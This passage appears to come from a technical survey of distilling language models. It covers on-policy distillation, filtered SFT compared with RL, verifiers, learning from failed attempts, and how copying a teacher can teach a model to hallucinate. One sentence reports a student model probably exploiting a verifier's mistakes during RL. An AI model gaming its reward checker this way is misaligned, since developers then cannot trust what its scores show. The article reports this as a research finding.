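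| 3-billion-parameter student | Rooms seen in training | Rooms not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| SFT on the teacher's runs | 32.1% | 25.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 65.7% | 60.5% |
| Teacher's steps from the student's situations | 84.3% | 82.1% |

The first and last methods both train on text that the teacher wrote, so most of the 52-point difference in rooms seen in training probably comes from where that text begins. The scores for the other methods come from an earlier paper whose set-up Sun and colleagues followed, so the comparison is less exact than one made within a single experiment. On a third set of harder tasks, both on-policy methods succeeded 10.7% of the time and SFT succeeded 5.0% of the time. The step-level method also needs only the teacher's text, so a developer can use it with a teacher whose probabilities are hidden.

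### When a better teacher does not help

A teacher with higher scores can make a student worse. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter student of R1 that other researchers had improved with RL. When they trained it to match its pre-RL version, it lost everything it had gained from RL. They then used a 7-billion-parameter student of R1 as the teacher. This teacher scored slightly higher than the RL-trained model, but the model still fell to about the same level as in the first experiment. Li and colleagues infer that the two teachers give nearly the same token probabilities on the text the student writes.

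They also ran the training in the other direction, with the pre-RL 1.5-billion-parameter model as the student. When the RL-trained version of the same size was the teacher, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. The 7-billion-parameter teacher, again the slightly better model, brought no improvement. The student's gain seems to depend on whether the teacher has learned something new that shows up in its token probabilities, and a benchmark score does not measure that.

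Teacher and student also need to assign high probability to similar tokens, which Li and colleagues call having compatible thinking patterns. They trained the same small student with each of two 4-billion-parameter teachers of broadly similar ability. The student reached higher accuracy with the teacher whose most likely tokens overlapped more with its own at the start. Later in training, the overlap became about equal for both teachers, but the difference in accuracy remained.

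SFT on the teacher's solutions can prepare the student for on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 200,000 of its teacher's solutions before on-policy distillation, and it stayed ahead of a student that skipped this step. The first student had also seen far more of the teacher's work, so some of its lead may come from the extra training.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, explain why it helps to start with SFT on the teacher's text. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.99, the student gives it 0.0001, and only one other token is possible. Forward KL would push the preferred token's logit up by 0.99, but reverse KL pushes it up by only 0.0014. With the full vocabulary, the student's probability can also shift to many other wrong tokens. In a small simulation by Zhang and colleagues,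 training gradually suppressed the token that the student had favoured, but the probability of the teacher's choice stayed near zero. SFT first raises the probability of the teacher's preferred tokens, so that later training can increase it further.

In one study, a severe failure arose because the student and teacher used different special tokens to mark the end of a response. Training made the student use its own marker less often without teaching it to use the teacher's, so its responses became longer and repetitive. When the teacher had to continue these responses, it often repeated itself too, so it gave the repetition high scores. Giving both models the same marker, or leaving the end markers out of the update, solved the problem.

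Zhang and colleagues also propose using forward KL only at positions where the student gives too little probability to the teacher's likely tokens. Across three student sizes, this raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points in mathematics and by 2.9 to 3.4 points in programming. The same experiments showed that on-policy distillation can narrow the range of problems a student can solve, much as RL can. After SFT, a 4-billion-parameter student averaged 47.0% on four mathematics tests and solved 71.5% of problems at least once in eight attempts. Ordinary on-policy distillation raised its average to 50.8% but lowered the share solved at least once to 67.2%.

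### Long attempts and unfinished ones

The teacher's scores are useful only if the teacher can continue well from the student's text. Li and colleagues cut long student attempts at various points and had the teacher finish them. When the teacher started after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points above the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the difference was 2 points. Training on attempts of at most 3,000 or 7,000 tokens worked best. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, training became unstable, first in the last tokens of each response and then in earlier ones.

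Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, similarly found that a 32-billion-parameter teacher became less accurate and less confident in the next token as the student's text got longer. An unsure teacher gives many tokens about the same log-probability, so its scores contain little information about which token is best. Liu and colleagues therefore add a reward for tokens after which the teacher becomes more confident. This raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average over six benchmarks by 2.6 points and helped more on longer attempts.

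Some of this decline may occur simply because a teacher that takes over late can have fewer tokens left to finish the attempt. Yang and colleagues controlled for this on geometry problems with diagrams, where they had a teacher continue unfinished student attempts both from an early point and from the end. The teacher finished 31 percentage points more attempts from the early point, but only 12 points more when it had the same number of tokens in both cases.

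In the same study, on-policy distillation did clearly worse than copying on Geometry3K, the set of geometry problems. The teacher had 8 billion parameters and the student 2 billion, and the teacher finished only 78% of its solutions within the limit of 1,536 tokens. With 900 training problems, students trained by SFT on the teacher's correct solutions were right 48.1% of the time, and those trained by on-policy distillation 40.2%. Of this 7.9-point difference, 6.6 points came from problems that only one of the two methods finished.

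In Yang and colleagues' experiments, on-policy distillation undid what SFT had taught students about finishing their solutions. The students finished 76% of their solutions after SFT, but only 62% after further training with on-policy distillation, about the same as before any training. Raising the length limit to 4,096 tokens let the SFT students finish many more solutions but barely helped those trained with on-policy distillation. When a student's solution ran on too long, the teacher gave the end marker a probability below 0.001 throughout, so a student that matched the teacher would also have kept writing.

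Seeing only correct solutions gave the SFT students an advantage. To measure its effect, Yang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's first attempt at every problem, right or wrong, finished or not. These students still scored 4.2 points higher than those trained with on-policy distillation, though an end marker was added to the unfinished solutions in their training data, which may have helped. On-policy distillation did well on a set of questions about charts, where the teacher finished 99% of its solutions. With 300 questions it reached 82.6%, close to the 84.0% that SFT reached with 3,000. Its lead over SFT with the same 300 questions shrank from 2.7 to 1.1 points after the researchers tuned how long SFT ran.

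### How much of the gain comes from the teacher

A student may improve during on-policy distillation for reasons largely unrelated to its teacher. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) examined the scores teachers gave the tokens of a 1.7-billion-parameter student's final answers. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative for a correct answer or positive for an incorrect one. This happened 30.6% of the time with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and 50.6% with a 235-billion-parameter one, which gave negative scores to nearly all answers. Yet students trained only on attempts with wrong scores did about as well as those trained on the rest.

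Wrong scores on the answer are not necessarily a problem. In the ice-cube example, the wrong answer also went unpenalized because the mistake came earlier. But Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher and gave a fixed score of −0.5 to the 20% of tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probability, and this improved the student's AIME 2024 accuracy about as much as ordinary on-policy distillation did. Making the penalty larger at positions where the student was more uncertain raised accuracy to 50.0%, compared with 35.1% for on-policy distillation. Much of the benefit in this setting seems to come from making improbable tokens rarer, which requires no teacher.

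The result may depend on the student. Qwen3 models have a mode for long reasoning, which Ding and Zhang had switched off. During training without a teacher, the student's responses grew to about 12,000 tokens, so it may have been recovering a skill it already had. The choice of teacher can also matter. Of the two teachers Li and colleagues tried with the same student, only the one that had learned something new through RL improved it. This suggests that making improbable tokens rarer isn't the whole explanation, since that should have worked with both teachers.

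### What outcome reward adds

A teacher can prefer a step that it could follow up successfully but the student could not. Suppose the teacher solves 95% of problems of some type and usually starts with method A, while the student usually starts with method B and rarely completes A.

| Opening | Teacher's use | Student's use | Student's success after it | Advantage for the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
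| A | 90% | 20% | 10% | −0.40 |
| B | 10% | 80% | 60% | +0.10 |

The student now succeeds 50% of the time. The advantage of an opening is the success rate after it minus this average. If the student copies the teacher's choice of opening but gets no better at completing A, its success rate falls to 15%. A small step towards a better teacher with forward KL raises the average reward when each response involves only one choice, as in the earlier example of excellent, mediocre and bad responses, but may not when later steps also matter.

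In *When to Follow the Teacher*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens with single tokens. In each of 512 attempts by a 1.7-billion-parameter student, they found the token on which teacher and student disagreed most, replaced it with the teacher's top choice, and let the student finish. The change turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%.

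Their method, advantage-based on-policy distillation, weights each of the teacher's preferred tokens by its advantage for the student. In the example, A gets a weight of 0.9 × (−0.40) = −0.36 and B gets 0.1 × 0.10 = +0.01, so training moves the student away from A. Measuring every advantage directly would take many extra attempts. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead estimate the weighted objective from ordinary attempts and their final rewards. For a token a that the student wrote, the estimate is

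R × [w × log S(a) − Σ T(b) × log S(b)],

where R is the attempt's reward minus the average reward of the other attempts at the same problem, w is T(a)/S(a), and the sum runs over all tokens b in the vocabulary. To keep rare tokens from dominating, the method caps w at 4 and limits the teacher's probabilities in the sum in the same way. If the attempt succeeded, training reinforces the tokens that the student wrote, especially those that the teacher also favours. If it failed, training makes those tokens less likely and promotes the teacher's alternatives.

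Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that a small enough update of this kind cannot lower the average reward if the student can change each probability freely. Adding a reward to the distillation objective does not guarantee this. For any fixed weighting of the reward and distillation terms, they construct a task on which a small step lowers the student's reward even though the teacher is better than the student.

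They also trained one student with several methods for 450 steps each. The table shows percent accuracy on problems held out from the training collection and on three competition tests.

| Method | Held-out problems | AIME 2024 | AMC | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.6 | 14.7 | 40.1 | 5.8 |
| SFT | 68.0 | 23.3 | 53.5 | 12.6 |
| RL | 71.8 | 22.3 | 51.4 | 10.6 |
| RL plus on-policy distillation | 72.8 | 25.0 | 55.8 | 12.1 |
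| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 73.2 | 32.1 | 61.8 | 16.0 |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 72.0 | 32.6 | 61.0 | 14.2 |
| Advantage-based | 78.4 | 35.0 | 65.1 | 15.8 |

Plain on-policy distillation beat both SFT and RL on all four tests, so having the student write the training text helped here, even with the teacher still as the target. Adding reward in the simple way lowered the three competition scores. Using reward to decide when to follow the teacher improved three of the four scores. The programming results were closer, and RL had the highest share of problems solved within ten attempts.

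Reward matters most once the student has caught up with the teacher. A student identical to its teacher gets no signal from on-policy distillation, but it can still learn from the advantage-based method and overtake the teacher. A possible drawback is that the method measures each advantage at the student's current skill level. In the example, it discourages A, even though a student that learned to complete A might eventually do better with it.

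### Use in recent open models

Developers of open models usually begin with supervised distillation and then switch to training on the student's own text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this procedure, adopted from Qwen3, for the small models in a family that handles both images and text. In the first phase, the students learn basic reasoning from the combined outputs of several teachers. In the second, they write their own responses, and training reduces the KL divergence between their probabilities and the teacher's. This order agrees with what Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues later found about preparing a student with SFT.

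The developers of MiMo, GLM-5 and other recent models use on-policy distillation and report substantial gains, according to Li and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues add DeepSeek-V4 to the list. The implementations differ in how much of the teacher's distribution they use. MiMo's developers score only the token the student wrote, while DeepSeek-V4's developers compute reverse KL over the whole vocabulary, which takes more memory. In Li and colleagues' tests, scoring the single token worked about as well as comparing the student's 64 most likely tokens at each position.

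## What a check on answers adds to a set of good examples

In Sabbaghi and colleagues' experiments, a student learned more from its teacher when an answer checker helped determine which of the teacher's tokens to follow. It isn't obvious why a check should help a developer who already has good examples. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) raises the same puzzle about the common practice of using a dataset to train a *reward model*, which scores texts, and then using those scores to train a policy with RL. A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that nothing computed from a dataset can hold more information about the dataset's source than the dataset does. The reward model can therefore only lose information, and the policy's own attempts add none because their scores come from that reward model. Training the policy directly on the data should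 work at least as well, but in practice it usually works worse.

### Why judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using pairs of summaries in which people had marked the one they preferred. They used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The offline version trained directly on the human pairs. For the online version, they first trained a reward model on the same pairs. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already been trained offline, without any new human judgements.

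One paper proves that both routes lead to the same policy if training finds the exact optimum and if reward models and policies can express the same scoring rules. It then considers five possible reasons the routes differ in practice and concludes that none fully explains the difference.

| Possible reason for the online advantage | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The policy's own attempts are valuable in themselves | Their scores come from a reward model trained on the old data |
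| Offline training lets the policy drift too far from its starting point | The difference appeared with the same penalty on drift in both versions |
| Online training is an easier optimisation problem | Both versions used the same optimiser, and nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still helped when one model had written all the summaries |
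| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar text | They were already more accurate on familiar text, which also needs explaining |

Swamy and colleagues favour a sixth explanation, the *generation-verification gap*, which means that for many tasks a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. In their maze example, someone can learn to judge routes from a few that reach the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk through the maze they have to know the right direction at every point. Neural networks also tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. The reward model can therefore learn a simple rule, and RL only has to search among policies that are best according to some simple rule, while direct training has to search among all policies.

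If this is right, online training should stop helping when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When the summaries were only two words long, online training improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that essentially counts how many words of a reference summary appear in the right order. A reward model needs the reference summary to apply this metric perfectly, and a policy that had the summary could output it. Online training brought no improvement on this metric, although another round of offline training helped slightly.

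The ROUGE-L result is more convincing than the one for two-word summaries, which exposure bias could explain just as well, because summaries that short leave almost no room for early mistakes to affect later tokens. The theory also predicts that the online advantage will vanish with enough data, but the advantage stayed about the same as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues suggest that even the full dataset was far too small to show the effect.

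Unlike preference data, a teacher's samples include no rejected texts, but distillation raises the same puzzle of how a check could help without adding information. If a teacher's mathematics solutions are all correct, a developer can copy the final answers into an answer key. A checker that uses this key has no information that the solutions lack. It may still help because comparing two numbers requires no learning, while the student has to learn to write a proof or a long calculation. An independent key does add information when the teacher gets a problem wrong. A test suite also adds information whenever it runs new code, because the result depends on what the code does.

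### Copying an expert or scoring one's own attempts

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, compare two ways of improving a base model. A *verifier-free* method trains the model to imitate n correct solutions from an expert. A *verifier-based* method uses n of the base model's own attempts, each with a score, without any expert solutions. Each model may write at most H tokens per problem, and it receives a reward of 1 for every token in that budget from the point where it reaches the right answer. With H = 10,000, a model that reaches the answer after 4,000 tokens receives about 6,000, so the reward favours short solutions as well as correct ones.

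The result needs two conditions. The base model's solutions must be *heterogeneous*, meaning they vary a lot in how quickly they reach the answer. The model's rewards must also be *anti-concentrated*, meaning that on every problem, the model has at least some fixed probability c of beating its average reward by a certain margin. This margin grows with the variety of the solutions and with how far the expert may differ from the base model.

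Under these conditions, the worst-case shortfall from the best permitted expert is at least on the order of H/√n for any verifier-free method and at most on the order of H/n for a simple verifier-based one. If H and n are both 10,000, then, ignoring constants, a copying student would lose reward worth at least about 100 tokens out of 10,000 in the worst case, while a student that learned from scores would lose at most about one token's worth. An expert with varied solutions makes many choices that a student can't learn from a limited number of examples, but the verifier-based method only has to learn which attempts score well.

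The constants matter at this size. The full bound for the verifier-based method is H/n times log(K/δ)/c, where K is the number of scoring rules the verifier might learn and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With a million possible rules, δ = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the bound is about 184 instead of 1 when H equals n. The bound for copying also has constants. The theorem shows that the gap grows in proportion to √H when H and n increase together, but not how large they must be before copying does worse than the verifier-based method.

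The theorem also requires the expert to stay close to the base model. Setlur and colleagues justify this by pointing out that students tend to memorise examples too unlike their own writing, and that developers often build the expert's data from the base model's own correct attempts. But this requirement excludes much of ordinary distillation. R1 can solve problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model would almost never solve, so copying R1 might make the small model better than any expert the theorem covers. The theorem is therefore compatible with DeepSeek's finding that its small models did better by copying R1 than by RL alone.

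Setlur and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task and on mathematics.

| Base model | Copying method | Method with a verifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-xl, artificial task | SFT on correct attempts | RL against a trained verifier | RL nearly matched the expert up to a large token budget, while SFT fell further behind |
| Llama, 3 and 8 billion parameters, MATH | SFT on several wrong solutions followed by a right one | Best-of-N search | Search was 8 times as efficient in tokens and 6 times in training data |
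| s1, 32 billion parameters, MATH500 and AIME | Supervised distillation from a Gemini reasoning model | Best-of-N search | Search scored higher at equal token budgets |

In the artificial task, the model had to write a hidden sequence of five numbers somewhere in its response. The eightfold difference in tokens comes from experiments with 16,384 training samples, and the sixfold difference in data comes from experiments with a budget of 4,096 tokens.

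In *best-of-N search*, a model writes N solutions and a verifier picks one. The s1 comparison used solutions of 512 or 1,024 tokens. Best-of-N doesn't change the model's parameters, so the mathematics results show that a check helps when answering questions, but not that RL would have trained a better student. Setlur and colleagues describe best-of-N as similar to one step of RL and say that full RL required too much compute at long token budgets.

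SFT beat best-of-N on mathematics problems where the base model's solutions varied little, and it beat RL on the artificial task when variety was low. Setlur and colleagues attribute the result against RL mainly to a less accurate verifier. At the largest token budgets in that task, RL fell slightly short of the expert, probably because the student was exploiting the verifier's mistakes.

### Copying only the answers that pass

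A developer can also use a verifier without RL. In *filtered SFT*, also known as rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the student writes many attempts, a verifier removes the wrong ones, and SFT trains the student on the rest. Setlur and colleagues' copying method for the artificial task was a form of filtered SFT, even though they call it verifier-free. A verifier chose the texts, but training then treated them all as equally good.

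*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) contains a short proof of how filtered SFT relates to RL. Let S₀ be the model that wrote the attempts, let E₀ be an average over those attempts, and let the reward r(y) be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The student's average reward is:

J(S) = E₀[r(y) × S(y)/S₀(y)]

For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Putting S(y)/S₀(y) in place of u gives:

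J(S) ≥ E₀[r(y) × log S(y)] + a constant

Filtered SFT maximises the first term on the right, so it raises a lower bound on the reward. At the start of training, when S = S₀, both sides are equal and have the same gradient, so the first step of filtered SFT is, on average, a step of RL.

The two objectives diverge as the student changes. If a correct response becomes ten times as likely, u is 10 but 1 + log u is only 3.3. If it becomes a tenth as likely, u is 0.1 and 1 + log u is −1.3. Filtered SFT therefore discourages the student from dropping any correct response in the data, while RL allows it if another correct response takes its place.

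In the earlier example with methods A and B and the wrong hybrid X, the filter would remove X and leave equal numbers of A and B. On these texts, the student that used both methods but was wrong 30% of the time would have a loss of 1.05, compared with 2.31 for the student that committed to A and was right 99% of the time. Filtered SFT would favor the less accurate student, because X adds nothing to the loss once the filter has removed it.

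*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) argues that a student trained without negative examples stays close to the model that wrote its training texts, which limits its progress. Sampling new attempts from the student after each round of training resets this limit.

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared filtered SFT with GRPO, the group-based form of RL from *DeepSeekMath*. The student, Qwen3-4B-Base, had to apply a series of instructions to a range of whole numbers, such as keeping the multiples of 7 and then multiplying them by 3, and report a single final number. The table shows its accuracy on 300 new problems after training on either 100 problems of mixed difficulty or only the 73 of these that it sometimes solved before training.

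| Training | 100 mixed problems | 73 sometimes solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| Filtered SFT, one round | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| Filtered SFT, three rounds | Not tested | 70.1% |
| RL | 78.8% | 77.8% |

RL on the 100 mixed problems raised accuracy on the hardest third of the test from 29% to 58%, while no version of one-round filtered SFT exceeded 30%. Both methods used 19,200 attempts at the mixed problems. Chaudhry tried nine settings for each version of one-round filtered SFT and only one for RL, so poor tuning of filtered SFT is unlikely to explain the gap. A filter keeps the most examples of what a student already does well, so only 595 of the 7,961 attempts that passed it came from hard problems.

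RL adjusts which problems it learns from, because a group of attempts that are all right or all wrong gives it no signal. The share of such groups rose from under 30% to more than 60% during training on the mixed problems. Chaudhry had predicted that limiting filtered SFT to the 73 useful problems would recover most of RL's advantage, but it recovered none. Three rounds of sampling recovered about 30%. The rest could come from learning from failures, comparing attempts within a group, 300 rounds of sampling instead of three, a higher learning rate or more attempts. These results come from one model and one artificial task.

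Filtered SFT comes much closer to RL when the student writes new attempts throughout training. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) used this method in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, with a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Filtered SFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
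| Filtered SFT with corrections | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Plain RL, +1 or −1 per attempt | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| The same, without all-right and all-wrong groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

The corrections account for how much the student has changed since it wrote each attempt, and they limit the size of updates. With these corrections, filtered SFT ended within a point of GRPO. It learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 rounds as its responses became less varied, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues found that GRPO's main advantage over plain RL was that it ignores problems on which every attempt fails. The results fit the proof that filtered SFT and RL start with the same step. They also suggest that much of the gap in Chaudhry's experiment came from using old attempts, though Chaudhry did not test filtered SFT with new attempts at every step.

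### What failed attempts teach

RL also uses the failed attempts that a filter would discard. These can help because the student learns from a limited number of attempts, and a single failure affects it differently from a single success. They would add nothing if only the average gradient mattered. The chances of failure and success add up to one, so making failures rarer is the same goal as making successes more common, and the two have the same gradient on average.

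Suppose the next token can be A, which leads to a wrong answer, or B or C, which both lead to right ones. The student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows how one attempt changes each token's logit.

| Attempt | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student writes A, reward −1 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Student writes B, reward +1 | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Student writes C, reward +1 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |

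Suppose answer A is wrong and answers B and C are both right. Rewarding B makes C less likely. Penalising A makes both B and C more likely, in proportion to their existing probabilities. If we weight each case by how often it occurs, rewarding successes and penalising failures have the same average effect. In practice, though, a student that learns only from successes may keep reinforcing the correct answers it happened to write first.

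In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. Some models learned only from correct attempts and others only from incorrect ones. Qwen3-4B scored 94.0% on the MATH benchmark after learning only from incorrect attempts, compared with 93.9% after GRPO. Learning only from correct attempts did not improve this model. Both kinds of training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on single attempts, but learning from correct attempts made its answers less varied.

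Qwen3-4B can already score 94.5% with its long-reasoning mode on. Zhu and colleagues had switched this mode off, so the training may have recovered an existing skill, as in Ding and Zhang's experiment. The table also suggests a limit to what a student can learn from failures. A penalty moves probability to alternatives the student already gives a reasonable chance, so it does little for a method the student would almost never try.

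Wrong answers can be particularly useful for training when they look plausible. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) studied multiple-choice questions and found that training on right answers did little to make plausible wrong answers less likely. Training on wrong answers made models better at identifying them, and near-misses had the greatest effect.

In an earlier paper, *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) looked at where in a solution the mistake occurs. They trained two 7-billion-parameter students on mathematics problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their fitted curves imply that doubling the dataset cut the error rate by only about 10% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and about 3% on the harder MATH benchmark. Further training on the student's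 own correct solutions helped as much as doubling the dataset, while learning from its failures step by step helped as much as making the dataset eight times larger.

Adding more of the student's correct solutions eventually stopped helping and then made GSM8K results worse. The checker tested only final answers, so solutions with wrong or irrelevant steps passed if those were correct. SFT then trained the student on these steps along with the good ones. When Setlur and colleagues deliberately inserted more such steps into correct solutions, training on those solutions made the student worse than before.

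To learn from failures, they looked for the step at which each wrong solution became hard to rescue:

1. The student writes wrong solutions to a problem.
2. It continues several times from each step of a wrong solution, and a checker records how often it reaches the right answer.
3. The method picks the first step with the lowest success rate.
4. DPO trains the student to prefer a correct solution to the wrong one up to and including that step.

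For example, if the student succeeds 60% of the time after steps 1 and 2 but only 10% after step 3, step 3 is probably where the solution went wrong. Penalising the whole attempt would also discourage steps 1 and 2. Setlur and colleagues found that DPO with ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions did not improve on SFT, so the eightfold gain depended on finding the bad step. Running the extra continuations also takes computation, which a comparison of dataset sizes leaves out.

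*Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) shows that filtering out wrong answers can discard a lot of useful reasoning. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,000 solutions from R1 that all had wrong final answers. The model scored only 5–10% lower across benchmarks than one trained on the same number of correct solutions to the same problems. It also did much better on AIME 2024 than Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. R1's failed attempts often include self-correction and changes of approach, which can help a student.

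### Can a student pass its teacher?

A student that copies its teacher perfectly can only match it, but removing the teacher's wrong answers first can let the student do better. If the teacher has an 80% chance of solving each problem, a student that copies only its correct solutions could in principle be right every time. But if the teacher always solves the same 80% of problems and never solves the rest, removing wrong answers leaves no examples for the hard problems. A student trained on reward can still learn to solve those, provided that it sometimes succeeds by itself.

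The best-known case is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by RL from games against itself. DeepMind's 2017 paper *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* compares it with a network of the same design trained on human games. The network trained on human games was better at predicting professional players' moves, but it played worse, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day of training. Go suits RL unusually well, however, because the rules determine the winner without error and a program can play as many games as computing power allows. AlphaGo Zero also searched ahead before each move, which gave its network better moves to learn from than the network would have chosen alone.

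A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher without an outside verifier. In *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a teacher answer each question many times and used the most common answer as the key if it appeared often enough. The student first trained on the teacher's solutions that matched the key. They then trained a reward model to prefer correct attempts to incorrect ones, and the teacher's correct solutions to the student's. Finally, the student trained by RL on the reward model's scores, including on questions for which the teacher had no reliable answer. The table shows percent accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter Llama student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K problems, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

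| Model | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 80.97 | 68.19 | 39.88 |
| Student, SFT on the teacher's solutions | 79.75 | 62.85 | 31.78 |
| Student, SFT on solutions that match the key | 79.91 | 62.86 | 34.50 |
| Student, RL without SFT first | 80.36 | 64.19 | 36.08 |
| Student, filtered SFT followed by RL | 83.02 | 64.24 | 40.02 |

The student outscored its teacher on two of the three tests, though its lead on MMLU-Pro is too small to mean much. The teacher was the only source of information about which answers were right, but its most common answer can be more reliable than a single attempt. The student also started close to its teacher on GSM8K, scoring 72.48% before any training. Trained the same way with a 70-billion-parameter teacher, the student scored 82.64% on GSM8K, more than ten points below that teacher's 93.18%.

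## Copying answers without the knowledge behind them

A correct solution to a mathematics problem is correct whoever writes it, so a checker can filter a teacher's solutions once and any student can train on the ones that pass. Responses to factual questions are harder to filter in advance, because whether a model should say "I don't know" depends on whether it could answer correctly or would be guessing. A student that copies its teacher's responses also copies the teacher's choices about when to answer, which may not suit the student's knowledge.

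### How true answers can teach guessing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an example in a 2023 talk summarised by The Decoder, a technology news site. Suppose the fine-tuning data contains a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If the film appeared in the model's pretraining data, the model learns to answer from knowledge it gained there. If not, it learns to name a film without that knowledge. This encourages *hallucination*, the production of plausible falsehoods, even though the answer in the fine-tuning data is true. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions but hallucinate more.

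Goldberg (2023) set out the argument in more detail in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. When a student cannot answer a training question, SFT may make it memorise only that one answer, which does little harm or good. If the student learns something more general, it learns to make answers up. Conversely, when the teacher writes "I don't know" to a question the student could have answered, the student learns to withhold answers it could give. Goldberg limits the argument to questions that a model has to answer from its own knowledge, which excludes tasks such as summarising a supplied text or writing a story.

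An earlier post, *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* by Leo Gao (2021), explains why even a well-trained copy will guess. Let h be a fact that the teacher knows and the student does not. The student's best prediction of the teacher's response y is:

S(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, h) × P(h|x), summed over the possible values of h

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to drawing a value of h with the probability the student assigns it, then writing what the teacher would write given that value. For example, a student asked for a stranger's birthday picks one of 365 dates and states it as confidently as the teacher would.

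Pretraining uses the same loss and has a similar problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that we can expect a model to make false statements even if all its training text is true. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, they expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

### A score for answering and abstaining

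Suppose a verifier gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −2 for a wrong answer. A student that would be right with probability p earns on average:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

If a right answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses 2, the student should answer only when it has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. With a penalty of c points for wrong answers, the threshold is c/(1 + c).

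The table applies this score to two questions, a teacher and two students.

| Model | Chance of being right on question 1 | Average score for answering | Chance of being right on question 2 | Average score for answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 95% | +0.85 | 40% | −0.80 |
| Student A | 90% | +0.70 | 80% | +0.40 |
| Student B | 30% | −1.10 | 20% | −1.40 |

The teacher should answer the first question and abstain on the second. Student A should answer both, and student B should answer neither. If both students copy the teacher, A gives up 0.40 points on the second question and B loses 1.10 on the first, so no single set of texts can suit both. Copying would work if the student's knowledge gaps matched the teacher's, because the student could then learn to link "I don't know" with its own uncertainty.

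Training on the same reward, by contrast, can push the two students in opposite directions. Suppose each student answers the first question half the time and abstains the other half. Student A's average reward is 0.35, and answering scores 0.35 above that, so training makes answering more likely. Student B's average reward is −0.55, and abstaining scores 0.55 above that, so training makes abstaining more likely.

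Goldberg points out that RL cannot reinforce "I don't know" if the student never writes it, and suggests using some SFT first to teach the phrase. Schulman similarly proposes using SFT to teach models how to express doubt and RL to teach them when to do so. Developers can still use reference answers during RL, and Goldberg suggests letting the student write its own response and having a second model compare it with the reference.

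### Style and facts in early copies of ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested what students learned from ChatGPT's output by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on a broad collection of its responses, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' responses to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated around 70% of the best student's as equal or better.

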